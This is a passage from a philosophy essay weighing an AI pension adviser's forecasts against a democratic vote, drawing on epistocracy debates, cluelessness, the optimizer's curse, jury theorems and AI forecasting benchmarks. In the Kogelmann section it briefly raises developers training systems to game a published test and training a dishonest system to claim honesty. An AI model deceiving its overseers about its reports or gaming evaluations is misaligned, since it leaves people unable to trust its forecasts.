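These versions matter because epistocrats already had an answer to the story about prejudice. Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, replied that some kinds of epistocracy escape the objection and that the objection to the others depends on questionable empirical assumptions. According to Ingham and Wiens, he was mainly thinking of selfish voting, and argued that voters are not selfish on average. Even if he is right, he has not dealt with unions, partisan reading habits or personality. Ingham and Wiens cite research that links conscientiousness, a personality trait, to good grades and, in some settings, to conservative views.

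Epistocrats also cannot simply measure who votes correctly, because they would have to know which option was best in each past election, and reasonable people disagree about that.

### What the doubt about informed voters supports

Ingham and Wiens conclude that there is no reason to expect the average voter chosen by exam to do better than the average voter in a democracy. Since epistocrats have little else to offer, there is no reason to take epistocracy seriously as a practical proposal. Ingham and Wiens do not claim that epistocracy would do worse, and they say that their objection gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage. They suspend judgement, whereas the humility defender argues from a similar doubt to a conclusion in favour of the vote.

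Even so, "no reason" is a stronger conclusion than their argument supports. Suppose that information is worth 10 points, and that hidden differences between informed and uninformed people might put the informed 20 points behind, have no effect, or put them 20 points ahead. Someone with no idea which is true should treat the three cases as equally likely. Overall, the informed would then be 10 points behind, 10 ahead or 30 ahead, which averages to 10 ahead. Ignorance about confounders makes the epistocrat's estimate far less certain but doesn't reduce it to zero, just as general doubt about forecasts doesn't reduce the adviser's $1,000 to zero.

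Ingham and Wiens's conclusion requires evidence that the hidden differences tend to count against informed voters, and there is some. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, cites studies which find that the best-informed citizens tend to be strongly partisan, and that strong partisans process political information in a more biased way than other people. Ingham and Wiens imagined this case, and it gives a reason to doubt informed voters in particular, whereas unspecified confounders could count for or against them. Ingham and Wiens might also reply that a slight expected advantage isn't enough to justify taking the vote away from millions of people. That may well be true, but they would then be arguing that there is too little evidence for such a change, no longer that there is none.

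Ingham and Wiens also see that their argument might seem to rule out all expertise. In response, they give the example of a panel of engineers choosing between two bridge designs. The engineers differ from the general public in class, gender and much else, but these differences are unlikely to affect which design they think is safer. If some engineers own shares in a construction firm, the government can exclude them. Selecting for knowledge is dangerous only when it also selects for other traits that worsen the decision. Ingham and Wiens think this is often a real possibility in politics and hard to rule out.

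### The same reasoning against democracy

Estlund had already noticed that his objection worked in both directions. He imagines a country that lets rural citizens vote in only some of its elections, to leave them free for farm work and not because anyone thinks them ignorant. A critic might complain that policy will neglect what rural people understand better than city dwellers. Estlund thinks the critic can't use this argument, because it claims special insight for one group, and a reasonable person may suspect that rural voters have offsetting faults, such as being too attached to tradition or irrationally fond of open spaces. He applies the same reasoning to the claim that victims of injustice know best what justice requires.

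Estlund concludes that comparisons of people's wisdom cannot justify either equal or unequal voting, at least in terms that every reasonable citizen must accept. A defense of equal voting would have to appeal to fairness or equal respect. He adds that he isn't sure he wants to defend equal voting in every case. Legislators and judges have more power than ordinary citizens, and a voter in Rhode Island has more influence over the make-up of Congress than a voter in New York.

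Gibbons develops this concession into an argument. Someone might defend universal suffrage by saying that each person is the best judge of her own interests. Caring about her interests may help a person vote well, but if she doesn't know what the candidates propose, she may still vote against those interests. Likewise, if class and race bias people's judgement, they do so for those who would fail the exam as well as for those who would pass it.

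Gibbons then turns from individual voters to whole electorates. Epistemic democrats defend democracy on the grounds that large or diverse groups can judge better than their members do alone. They often cite a theorem named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if ignorance or a misleading campaign lowers each voter's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time. Epistemic democrats also cite a theorem by Hong and Page, which shows that under certain conditions a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individuals. Gibbons replies that a diverse electorate may also be polarised or ignorant, and that either could cancel the benefit of diversity.

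Gibbons concludes that a country considering a move from epistocracy to democracy would have no reason to expect better decisions from the newly enfranchised citizens. Mill argued that giving women the vote was just and would also improve society. Gibbons thinks the demographic objection undermines Mill's prediction, though not his appeal to justice. He thinks it also counts against current proposals to give young people heavier votes so that governments will care more about the distant future. The young have a greater stake in the future, but they may be less mature, and nobody knows which trait would matter more.

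Gibbons's conclusion has the same problem as Ingham and Wiens's. He shows that an offsetting fault is possible, and often plausible, but a possible fault does not remove every reason to expect an improvement. If there is good evidence that a diverse electorate judges better, and no evidence about whether polarisation would cancel the gain, the electorate's diversity still counts in its favour.

Gibbons argues that even if democracy has intrinsic value, it still matters whether citizens judge well, because instrumental value can sometimes outweigh intrinsic value. Otherwise, a fair procedure that reliably led to catastrophe would be better than an unfair one that led to good results. He notes that most theories of democracy permit undemocratic decisions when nothing else would prevent a sufficiently bad outcome. His view still requires both sides to have evidence about particular groups making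 particular decisions, so it does not defend rule by the informed.

### Citizens and experts without the knowledge

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), doubted both sides, and more thoroughly. "Technocracy" normally means government by experts, but Friedman used the word for any politics that aims to solve social and economic problems, whoever makes the decisions. By this definition, a voter who chooses plan D because she expects it to raise incomes is also a technocrat. She needs to know the same things as the ministry's economists: how widespread the problem is, what causes it, whether the remedy will work, and what it will cost.

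Friedman argued that much of this knowledge is hard for anyone to get, because policies work by changing what people do, and people act on their own interpretations of their situation. One worker may see a higher pension contribution as savings and carry on as before, while another sees it as a tax and retires early. If ideas vary from person to person, and between the people who make a policy and those who live under it, predictions will go wrong. Friedman did not rule out prediction, since schools and mass media give people many ideas in common, but he wanted social scientists to find out case by case how far people agree.

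He thought that both groups were bad at this. Experts know that policies can backfire, but the more they learn, the more easily they dismiss whatever doesn't fit their theories. He argued, for example, that economists had evidence against their accounts of the 2008 financial crisis and explained it away. Voters have no such theories to protect, but he thought many of them assume that good intentions produce good results, and so never ask whether a policy might backfire. An essay published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, makes the related claim that people can form political opinions only if they don't notice how much they would need to know.

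Friedman did not infer from this that citizens should decide. He saw a poor choice between open-minded voters who overlook side effects and knowledgeable experts who have become dogmatic, and thought nobody could know whether either group's mistakes would outweigh the good it did. Where possible, he preferred arrangements that let people leave what makes them unhappy, because people can judge whether something suits them more easily than they can choose what suits a whole society. Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, credits him with challenging the simple contrast between populism and technocracy, but objects that his definition leaves out other dimensions of democratic politics. The criticism is fair for elections, since people also vote out of loyalty or to protest. It has less force in the pension case, where the voters and the adviser have the same goal.

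### From choosing voters to choosing an adviser

Epistocrats have already proposed something close to an AI adviser, which Brennan calls Government by Simulated Oracle. Officials would survey citizens' political preferences, test their political knowledge and record traits such as age, race and income. A statistical model would then estimate what the same population would want if everyone had a perfect score on the test. The rich would gain no extra votes, because the model would keep the population's make-up unchanged. Ingham and Wiens object that the model can adjust only for what the officials have recorded. Among citizens of the same age, race and income, some may learn more about politics because they are more ambitious or more partisan. If these traits also influence their opinions, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge will wrongly include the effects of ambition or partisanship.

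This criticism does not apply to the adviser in the pension case, which forecasts incomes rather than what better-informed citizens would want. No exam decides whose votes count, so nobody gains power through schooling or partisan enthusiasm. But the ministry will probably choose the adviser that does best on a test, such as predicting the effects of earlier pension reforms. Whatever earned a system its high score may also cause its errors. Suppose a developer trained its system on economists' published studies of those reforms. The system would do well on the test, partly because its training data included the answers. It would also have learned any mistake the studies share, such as assuming that workers rarely change their retirement date when the rules change. If plan A gives people a strong incentive to retire early, the system with the best score could make the worst forecast.

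With household income as the agreed measure, choosing a forecasting system looks more like choosing engineers than choosing voters, because party loyalty and social background don't directly affect the choice. However, engineers can test a design under heavy loads before a bridge opens, and they have seen many similar bridges stand or fall. A pension reform takes decades to show its effects, so the ministry would have much less evidence that its chosen system had no hidden fault. The possibility of such a fault is a good reason to assume that the system's typical error is larger than the test suggests, but it is not by itself a reason to favour D.

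Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, also asks whether anyone can identify competent voters. He argues that a competent voter must reason well, follow current events, know some social science, know which policies are morally permissible, and be motivated to vote accordingly. An exam can test knowledge and reasoning, and perhaps moral reasoning, but not motivation, because someone who doesn't care about justice will still claim to care if a vote depends on it.

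The officials might look for a trait that usually goes with moral motivation, such as volunteering. Kogelmann thinks this would work only until the officials started to use it. If volunteers are mostly conscientious people, a rule that gives the vote to volunteers will attract others who volunteer only to get the vote, and after a few years volunteering will be weak evidence of anyone's motives. Critics may answer that nobody would give up their weekends for a single vote that almost never matters. Kogelmann replies that people already vote even though it almost never matters, and that many do so to show support, as sports fans do when they cheer. Fans spend a good deal of time and money showing support.

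Something similar could happen to an AI adviser. If ministries buy whichever system does best on a published test, developers will train their systems to do well on it, and a high score will become weaker evidence of good forecasting. A ministry would learn as little from asking a system whether its reports are honest as from asking a voter whether she wants to do right, since a developer can train a dishonest system to answer yes. The pension case assumes an honest adviser, but a real ministry would have to find one. It would have some advantages over Kogelmann's officials, because it could run the system through thousands of invented cases and keep the test secret. Kogelmann rejects secrecy for voters because citizens would not know why some people could vote and others could not, but a ministry does not owe software an explanation of its test.

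Kogelmann argues that a voter exam that removed some kinds of failure would not necessarily improve on democracy. If an exam excluded the ignorant, the irrational and those who cannot follow the issues, two of his five sources of injustice would remain, immoral voting and corrupt voting. He compares this to a car with two dangerous defects, which is a worse buy than a car with five if its two defects cause accidents more often. He doesn't know whether an imperfect epistocracy would do better than democracy, and he thinks nobody has enough evidence to say. Similarly, an AI adviser that never gets bored and never favours the better-looking candidate has fewer kinds of weakness than an electorate, but the comparison should depend on how often each chooses the worse plan and how much harm this does.

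### Rule by an AI that is right more often

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it. The demographic objection has little force under this definition, which assumes that no hidden fault outweighs the AI's knowledge. Ingham and Wiens warn that defining epistocracy this way makes it an aspiration rather than a proposal, because it is still an open question how anyone would find such a ruler. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to put an AI in charge, but it doesn't weaken Donahue's argument, since he asks what would be wrong with AI rule even if it worked.

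His answer is the Collective Moral Achievement Objection, which holds that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose a country votes, after years of argument, to guarantee its poorest pensioners a decent income. Its citizens have done something together that they can be proud of. If an AI imposed the same guarantee, the pensioners would be just as well off, but the citizens would not have achieved it themselves.

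This reason to value democracy does not depend on doubt, and Donahue intends it to hold however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. It therefore avoids the symmetry objection, but people who voted against the guarantee may not see it as their achievement, and a country that repeatedly chooses badly may have a record that nobody is proud of. Donahue could answer that a people needs the opportunity for such achievements, and that an opportunity worth having includes the chance to fail. He would still have to say how much that opportunity is worth when the alternative is $1,000 a year for the average household.

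His argument also gives no special support to plan D. If citizens voted for A on the adviser's recommendation, a good result would still count as part of their record. If the government enacted A against their vote, they would lose one chance to add to that record, while a law giving the adviser standing authority over pensions would take away every later chance in that field.

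## Whether doubt about the AI and doubt about the voters are equal

The adviser and the voters may both be wrong, but one may be more likely to be wrong than the other. The symmetry objection defeats general doubt only if an unspecified mistake is as likely to favour A as to favour D. Moral philosophers have debated the same assumption when discussing the distant effects of ordinary actions.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

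In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about the consequences of our actions, because the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) illustrates the worry with someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows from the decision to stop.

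One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Greaves rejects this as a claim about what will actually happen, because the size of the sum of many independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, tends to grow with the square root of their number. Suppose the adviser is exactly right that the effects it can foresee favour A by $1,000, and there are a hundred other independent effects, each worth $100 to the average household and as likely to favour A as D. On average, their total will be about $800 in one direction or the other. About one time in seven, they will favour D by more than $1,000, making D the better plan.

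Unknown effects do cancel in the calculation of expected value. Greaves points out that for any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. A citizen who gives such pairs of stories equal probability will be less sure that A is better, but will still expect it to be better by $1,000. According to the symmetry objection, the mere possibility that forecasts fail likewise makes the citizen less sure without changing the expected values.

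Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A citizen who knows nothing about the pension plans might consider two cases, that A is better by more than $500 and that it isn't, and give each a probability of one half. If she considers three cases, that A is better by more than $500, that D is, and that the gap is smaller, she will give the first one third. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Without one, nobody could say that a coin they know nothing about has an even chance of landing heads, and doctors could not draw conclusions from medical trials, because the usual analysis begins with a prior that favours no particular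 result.

The symmetry objector needs Greaves to be right here. If no version of the principle holds, he can't say that unspecified errors are equally likely to favour A and D. But the humility defender can't say that they are more likely to favour D either, so she gains nothing from Lenman's objection.

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem in different cases, which she calls complex. In these, we have some reason to think one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the reasons. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. No sensible principle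 tells us to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The pension case doesn't depend on where that distinction is drawn, because the doubts that matter there have specific reasons behind them. If plan A makes workers save more, the extra savings may finance investment and raise wages, but the workers will also spend less in shops, which may lead firms to invest less. Some may retire earlier once they have larger pensions. Each mechanism has a direction, but economists disagree about its size. The general doubt that forecasts often fail is simple and cancels, but doubt about how many workers will retire early is complex, and there is no reason to expect it to cancel.

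### Imprecise probabilities

Someone could argue that a rational citizen should still settle on a single probability, and Greaves allows that this may be correct. She also explores the alternative that a person should hold a range of probabilities when the evidence does not single out one set.

In the earlier calculation, a citizen with no leaning towards either plan cut the adviser's estimate of $1,000 to $200. Now suppose that, because of the conflicting arguments, she cannot say where the middle of her prior should be, and anything from $500 in D's favour to $500 in A's favour seems equally defensible. Her revised estimate then ranges from $200 in D's favour to $600 in A's favour.

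Greaves sets out several rules for choosing in this situation. A liberal rule permits a plan unless another plan does better on every set of probabilities in the range, so the citizen may choose either A or D. A restrictive rule forbids a plan if another plan does better on even one of those sets, so she may choose neither, although she has to pick one. Under a further rule, it can be indeterminate whether a plan is permissible.

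The liberal rule helps the humility defender where precise probabilities did not. A citizen who was bound to prefer A may now choose D, and if she gives the vote even a little weight of its own, she can let it decide. But her doubt permits A just as much as D, so only the weight she gives the vote favours D. The rule would also exclude D if the adviser had reported a gain of $3,000, because her revised estimates would then run from $200 to $1,000, all in A's favour.

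### Why the top-scoring plan is probably overrated

An adviser whose individual estimates are as likely to be too high as too low will still tend to overrate the plan it recommends. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the ministry asks the adviser to draw up twenty pension reforms and recommend the one that looks best. In truth, all twenty would leave households exactly as well off as D. The adviser's estimate of each has a typical error of $1,000, and the errors are independent. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the adviser will recommend the plan with the most flattering error. On average, that estimate will be about $1,870 too high. The overstatement depends on how many plans the adviser compares:

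| Equally good plans compared | Average overstatement of the top estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $560 |
| 5 | $1,160 |
| 10 | $1,540 |
| 20 | $1,870 |
| 100 | $2,510 |

Shared errors reduce the problem. If the adviser misjudges wage growth in the same way for every plan, that mistake doesn't change how the plans rank. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the highest of twenty estimates would be about $930 too high.

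The search can still be worthwhile. Suppose the quality of the twenty plans has a spread of $500, and on average they are as good as D. The top estimate will then average about $2,090, and the plan behind it will be better than D by about $420, so the recommendation is good but the estimate is too high.

The ministry can correct the number by combining each estimate with a prior, as in the earlier arithmetic. If the prior and the typical error are the same for every plan, this multiplies each estimate by the same fraction, here one fifth. An estimate of $2,000 becomes $400 and one of $1,500 becomes $300, so the plans stay in the same order. Any plan with a positive estimate also stays ahead of D.

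The order can change if the plans differ in how uncertain they are. Suppose the plan estimated at $1,500 closely resembles schemes in other countries, so its typical error is only $500. Its corrected estimate is then $750, which puts it above the plan estimated at $2,000. The order can also change if the ministry had different prior expectations for the two plans. Suppose the typical error is $1,000 for both, but earlier research gave the ministry reason to expect a gain of $200 from the plan estimated at $1,500. Its corrected estimate is then $460, and it again ranks above the other plan.

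Novel plans matter most because the adviser has less evidence about them, so its errors are likely to be larger. Suppose ten of the twenty plans are familiar, with a typical error of $500, and ten are novel, with a typical error of $2,000. If all of them are equally good, the top estimate will be for a novel plan about 98 times in 100 and will be about $3,100 too high on average. An adviser that ranks plans by raw estimates will therefore tend to recommend the plans it has the least evidence about.

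This gives a defender of D a specific reason to think the $1,000 figure is too high, if it came out of a wide search and A is unlike anything in the adviser's data. But that doesn't put D ahead unless she also has reason to expect less from plans like A than from D, and she would have to check that D isn't equally novel. If D were untried and A copied a scheme that another country has run for forty years, the same correction would favour A. The curse also applies to votes. Parties put forward the plans that seem most attractive, and the winner is the one that most impressed the voters, so its supporters should also expect to be disappointed.

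### What a majority can know

The best-known reason to trust the voters more than the adviser is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 independent voters are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With a million voters the majority is almost never wrong, so an adviser would need an extraordinary record to match it.

The earlier result depends mostly on the assumption that voters judge independently, but voters watch the same television programmes, hear the same campaign slogans and talk to one another. Suppose that on two thirds of questions the public debate is informative and each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, while on the remaining third a popular misconception lowers this to 45 per cent. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of a million voters will almost always be right when the debate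 is informative and almost always wrong when it isn't, so it will be right about 67 per cent of the time, and adding more voters will make practically no difference. The 101 independent voters in the earlier example had the same average ability, but their majority was right 84 per cent of the time.

The same problem arises if voters estimate the income gap. Suppose each voter's estimate is off by $10,000, ten times as much as the adviser's. If the errors are independent, the average estimate of a million voters will be off by about $10. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the average will be off by about $1,000, no better than the adviser's estimate. A vote records only whether an estimate is above or below zero, but in a large electorate with errors of this kind, the majority will fall on the same side as the average.

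In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore put more weight on the diversity of citizens' ways of thinking. She argued that it is safest to include everyone, since nobody knows in advance which problems politics will raise or whose perspective will help solve them.

Part of the case for diversity is arithmetic, because the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three citizens estimate A's advantage at −$500, $300 and $1,400, and the truth is $600. They are wrong by $1,100, $300 and $800, but their average estimate, $400, is wrong by only $200. If they had all been wrong by the same amount in the same direction, averaging would not have helped. Adding people with wild guesses increases both the variance and the members' average squared error, so more diversity does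 not always make the group more accurate.

Landemore also relied on Hong and Page's theorem about diverse groups of problem-solvers, which assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it. This assumption fits some political problems, such as finding the cheapest route for a road, where a group can add up the cost of each proposal. It doesn't fit the pension vote, because no one can tell by comparing A and D which would leave households better off. Discussion can also make people's opinions more alike, which reduces the independence that the jury theorem requires. Diversity might still help, because each worker knows something about when she would retire under plan A, which the adviser has to guess. A yes-or-no vote passes on little of this knowledge, but a survey could pass it on to both the adviser and the public.

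AI forecasts have correlated errors too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the same forecasting requests twice and found an average correlation of 97 per cent between the two sets of answers. Asking one system a thousand times is therefore very different from consulting a thousand independent jurors. Using several systems helps if their mistakes differ. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that developers of forecasting bots deliberately add models whose forecasts correlate weakly with the rest. The need to look for such models suggests that the leading ones often err together. If the systems all learned from the same economics literature, a ministry that consulted five of them might get the same mistake from each.

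### How well AI systems forecast

Researchers have tested AI forecasts in enough detail that nobody has to rely on general impressions of them. Most of the tests use questions about events. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so models could not have read the answers during training. Language models did worse at that time than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The gap had narrowed by October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. These are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. By October 2025 the median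 forecast of the general public had fallen to twenty-second on the benchmark, from second a year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline.

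The benchmark also shows how the optimizer's curse affects the choice of forecaster. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, human and machine, by August 2026. Forecasters answering market questions receive the current market price, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions to test did worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The top scorer among 500 equally good forecasters would on average appear about three standard errors better than it is, so a ministry that buys the system at the top of a league table should expect it to do worse than its score suggests.

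Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Humans still took the top four places on the individual leaderboard for summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding many weaker forecasters did not cancel out their errors. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the contest covers only four months and that its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

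On this evidence, the best AI systems forecast near-term events about as well as the best people and better than the public. But the public forecasters in these tests are not an electorate, and electorates do not answer this kind of question.

### From events to the effects of policies

Nobody can check the $1,000 gap between A and D the way they can check a forecast of an event, and skill at forecasting events may not carry over to estimating such gaps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes forecasts of events from conditional and causal forecasts. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some condition holds. Suppose rich countries are more likely to adopt plans like A. Then "if a country adopts A, its pensioners will be well off" is a good conditional forecast, even if A does nothing for them. A causal forecast has to isolate the difference A makes.

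That essay reports that, about a year before it appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at such questions. They are also testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on, so they can observe both outcomes, whereas a country can observe only the outcome of the pension plan it adopts.

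The choice of questions also limits the benchmarks in more ordinary ways. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and that a Metaculus series includes questions about podcast rankings. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* say that AI does well where data are plentiful, as in sport or finance, but struggles with geopolitical judgement where data are sparse. In this respect, a novel pension reform is more like geopolitics than sport or finance.

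Experiments come closer to the adviser's task, because a randomised experiment measures the difference a treatment makes. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in each condition and calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts and correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when the model's training ended. But the model systematically overestimated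 the size of the effects, and it did less well on a second collection of 15 very large studies. Overestimates matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two messages works better, but they matter a good deal to a minister who wants to know whether $1,000 a household is enough to justify overriding a vote.

Simulating the public is also risky. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that a model whose simulated respondents look like real ones may still be wrong about what an intervention changes.

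Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast the effects directly. She then compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026, the latest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people). Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting that every treatment would do nothing and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

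The forecasts were somewhat too extreme. Vivalt fitted lines relating the forecasts of the three newest models to the reported effects, and the slopes were between 0.86 and 0.90. A slope of 1 would mean that a larger forecast went with an equally larger effect. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. This could help a ministry correct for the optimizer's curse, which requires knowing which plans the adviser is least sure about.

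Forecasts that are good on average may still be too imprecise for the pension decision. If household incomes in the pension country had a standard deviation of $20,000, an error of 0.053 standard deviations would be about $1,060, roughly the size of the gap in dispute. Part of Vivalt's measured error comes from noise in the studies themselves, so the forecasts are somewhat better than that figure implies. But her sample also favours the models. She could match only a minority of her initial 14,103 questions to published results, and she chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Almost all were randomised trials, which measure a treatment given to some people while everyone else carries on as before. A national pension plan changes wages, share prices and government budgets for everybody at once. A trial would miss those effects, and the result would take decades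 to arrive.

### What would make the doubts unequal

For a citizen with no other information, the adviser's estimate of $1,000 in A's favour and a vote equivalent to an estimate of $1,000 in D's favour cancel out only if their typical errors are equal. If the adviser's typical error is $1,000 and the electorate's is $2,000, the combined estimate is $600 in A's favour, and if the electorate's is $500, it is $600 in D's favour.

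With a million voters who are each wrong by $10,000, the electorate's error is $2,000 if the correlation between their errors is 0.04, and $500 if it is 0.0025. Individual voters are equally poor judges in both cases, so evidence that voters are fallible or poorly informed cannot distinguish the two electorates. Researchers would have to ask people what they expect from A and D, and check whether they make mistakes in the same direction on similar questions. The past performance of democracies is also relevant, although a good record might be due as much to courts and free newspapers as to voters' judgement.

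The ministry should examine the adviser's error just as closely, asking how many plans the adviser compared before recommending A, how far A lies from the reforms in its data, and how well it predicted the effects of national reforms it had not seen. The tests of 2025 and 2026 make it unreasonable to dismiss its estimate as guesswork, particularly if A is a modest change of a kind that economists have often studied. They give much less support to an estimate for a reform that no country has tried. A humility defender who can show that the adviser's errors are larger than the electorate's, or that they tend to make A look better than it is, has a reason to prefer D. If the same investigation instead showed that most voters shared a misconception the adviser had avoided, she would have a reason to prefer A.

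## Keeping the existing arrangement as the default

Some defenders of democracy accept that doubt favours neither plan, but argue that when the evidence leaves two options level, a country should keep the one it has, which is democracy. This reply makes democracy the default, the option that stands unless a sufficient case is made for another. It supplies the further premise needed to answer the symmetry objection, without claiming that voters are wise.

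A default that only breaks ties will seldom decide anything. A citizen with no prior leaning still expected A to do better by $200 after allowing for the adviser's errors, so she had no tie to break. She would have one if the vote and the adviser's estimate cancelled out, or if such different priors seemed defensible that she could reasonably choose either plan. To protect the vote in other cases, the default must keep the existing arrangement unless the expected gain from changing it exceeds some threshold. Anyone who proposes such a default has to explain how they set that threshold.

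### The policy in force and the way of deciding

"What we have" can mean the existing policy or the existing procedure. If voters want to keep the current pension scheme and the AI adviser recommends replacing it, both readings favor keeping the scheme. But voters sometimes choose radical change. Suppose a majority votes to abolish the state pension and give every worker a private investment account. The adviser recommends keeping the current scheme, and estimates that this would leave the average household $1,000 a year better off. If doubt means that a country should keep its existing policy, the government should follow the adviser.

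| Voters choose | Adviser recommends | A default for the existing policy favours | A default for voting as the existing procedure favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| the current scheme | a new plan | the voters | the voters |
| a new plan | the current scheme | the adviser | the voters |
| a new plan | a different new plan | neither | the voters |

Someone who wants to side with the voters in all three cases therefore needs a default that favors the existing procedure, which is harder to define than an existing pension scheme. In the pension case, the law allows the government to enact either plan, so enacting A against the vote might break with custom but not with any rule. Real democracies also leave many decisions to judges, central bankers and civil servants, and a default for the existing procedure protects those arrangements as well as voting. It counts heavily against a law that gives the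 adviser standing authority over pensions, less against a government that follows the adviser once, and hardly at all against a government that publishes the advice before people vote.

The default is also unclear if citizens vote to give the adviser standing authority, because following that vote would respect the existing procedure but also end it, at least for pensions.

### What it costs to change

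The simplest reason to keep an arrangement is that replacing it is expensive. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give the example of the United States switching to the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but switching might cost more than it gained. A person can therefore oppose a change without believing the present arrangement is the best.

The cost of switching is the one thing that makes doubt about the adviser favor the side that wants no change. Suppose that moving from the current scheme to plan A would cost each household $7,000 once, and that A would last thirty years. Ignoring interest, a gain of $1,000 a year would repay the cost in seven years. The citizen's doubt reduces the expected gain to $200 a year but leaves the cost unchanged, so repayment would take thirty-five years and the switch is no longer worth making. If the voters had chosen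 a new plan that was just as expensive to introduce, the two costs would cancel, leaving her with the comparison she had before counting them. If they had chosen private accounts while the adviser preferred the current scheme, the $7,000 would count against the voters' choice.

Bostrom and Ord warn that such costs are easy to exaggerate, because a country bears them once and may enjoy the benefits permanently. A government can also reduce them. Cutting the pension of a 58-year-old woman who saved little because she expected it would harm her in a way it would not harm a school leaver, since she can't go back and save more. But the government could apply the new rules only to people under 40. People's reliance on the old rules is then a reason to phase the reform in, and only sometimes a reason to abandon it.

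People have expectations about the procedure too. Those who lose a vote often accept the result because they expect another chance to win. If the government enacts A against the vote, both sides learn that winning may not be enough. Barrett (2020) argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that where a country's capacity to improve depends on public trust and participation, the distrust an unpopular policy would cause is a reason against it, even if the policy would do good in the short term. This seems to be the strongest cost-based reason to follow the vote, but the size of the cost depends on how citizens would react, which may vary a great deal. In a country where most people would be glad to see an AI replace some of their politicians, as a narrow majority of Europeans told the IE University survey in 2021, ignoring a vote might cause less resentment than democrats expect.

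### What old institutions may know

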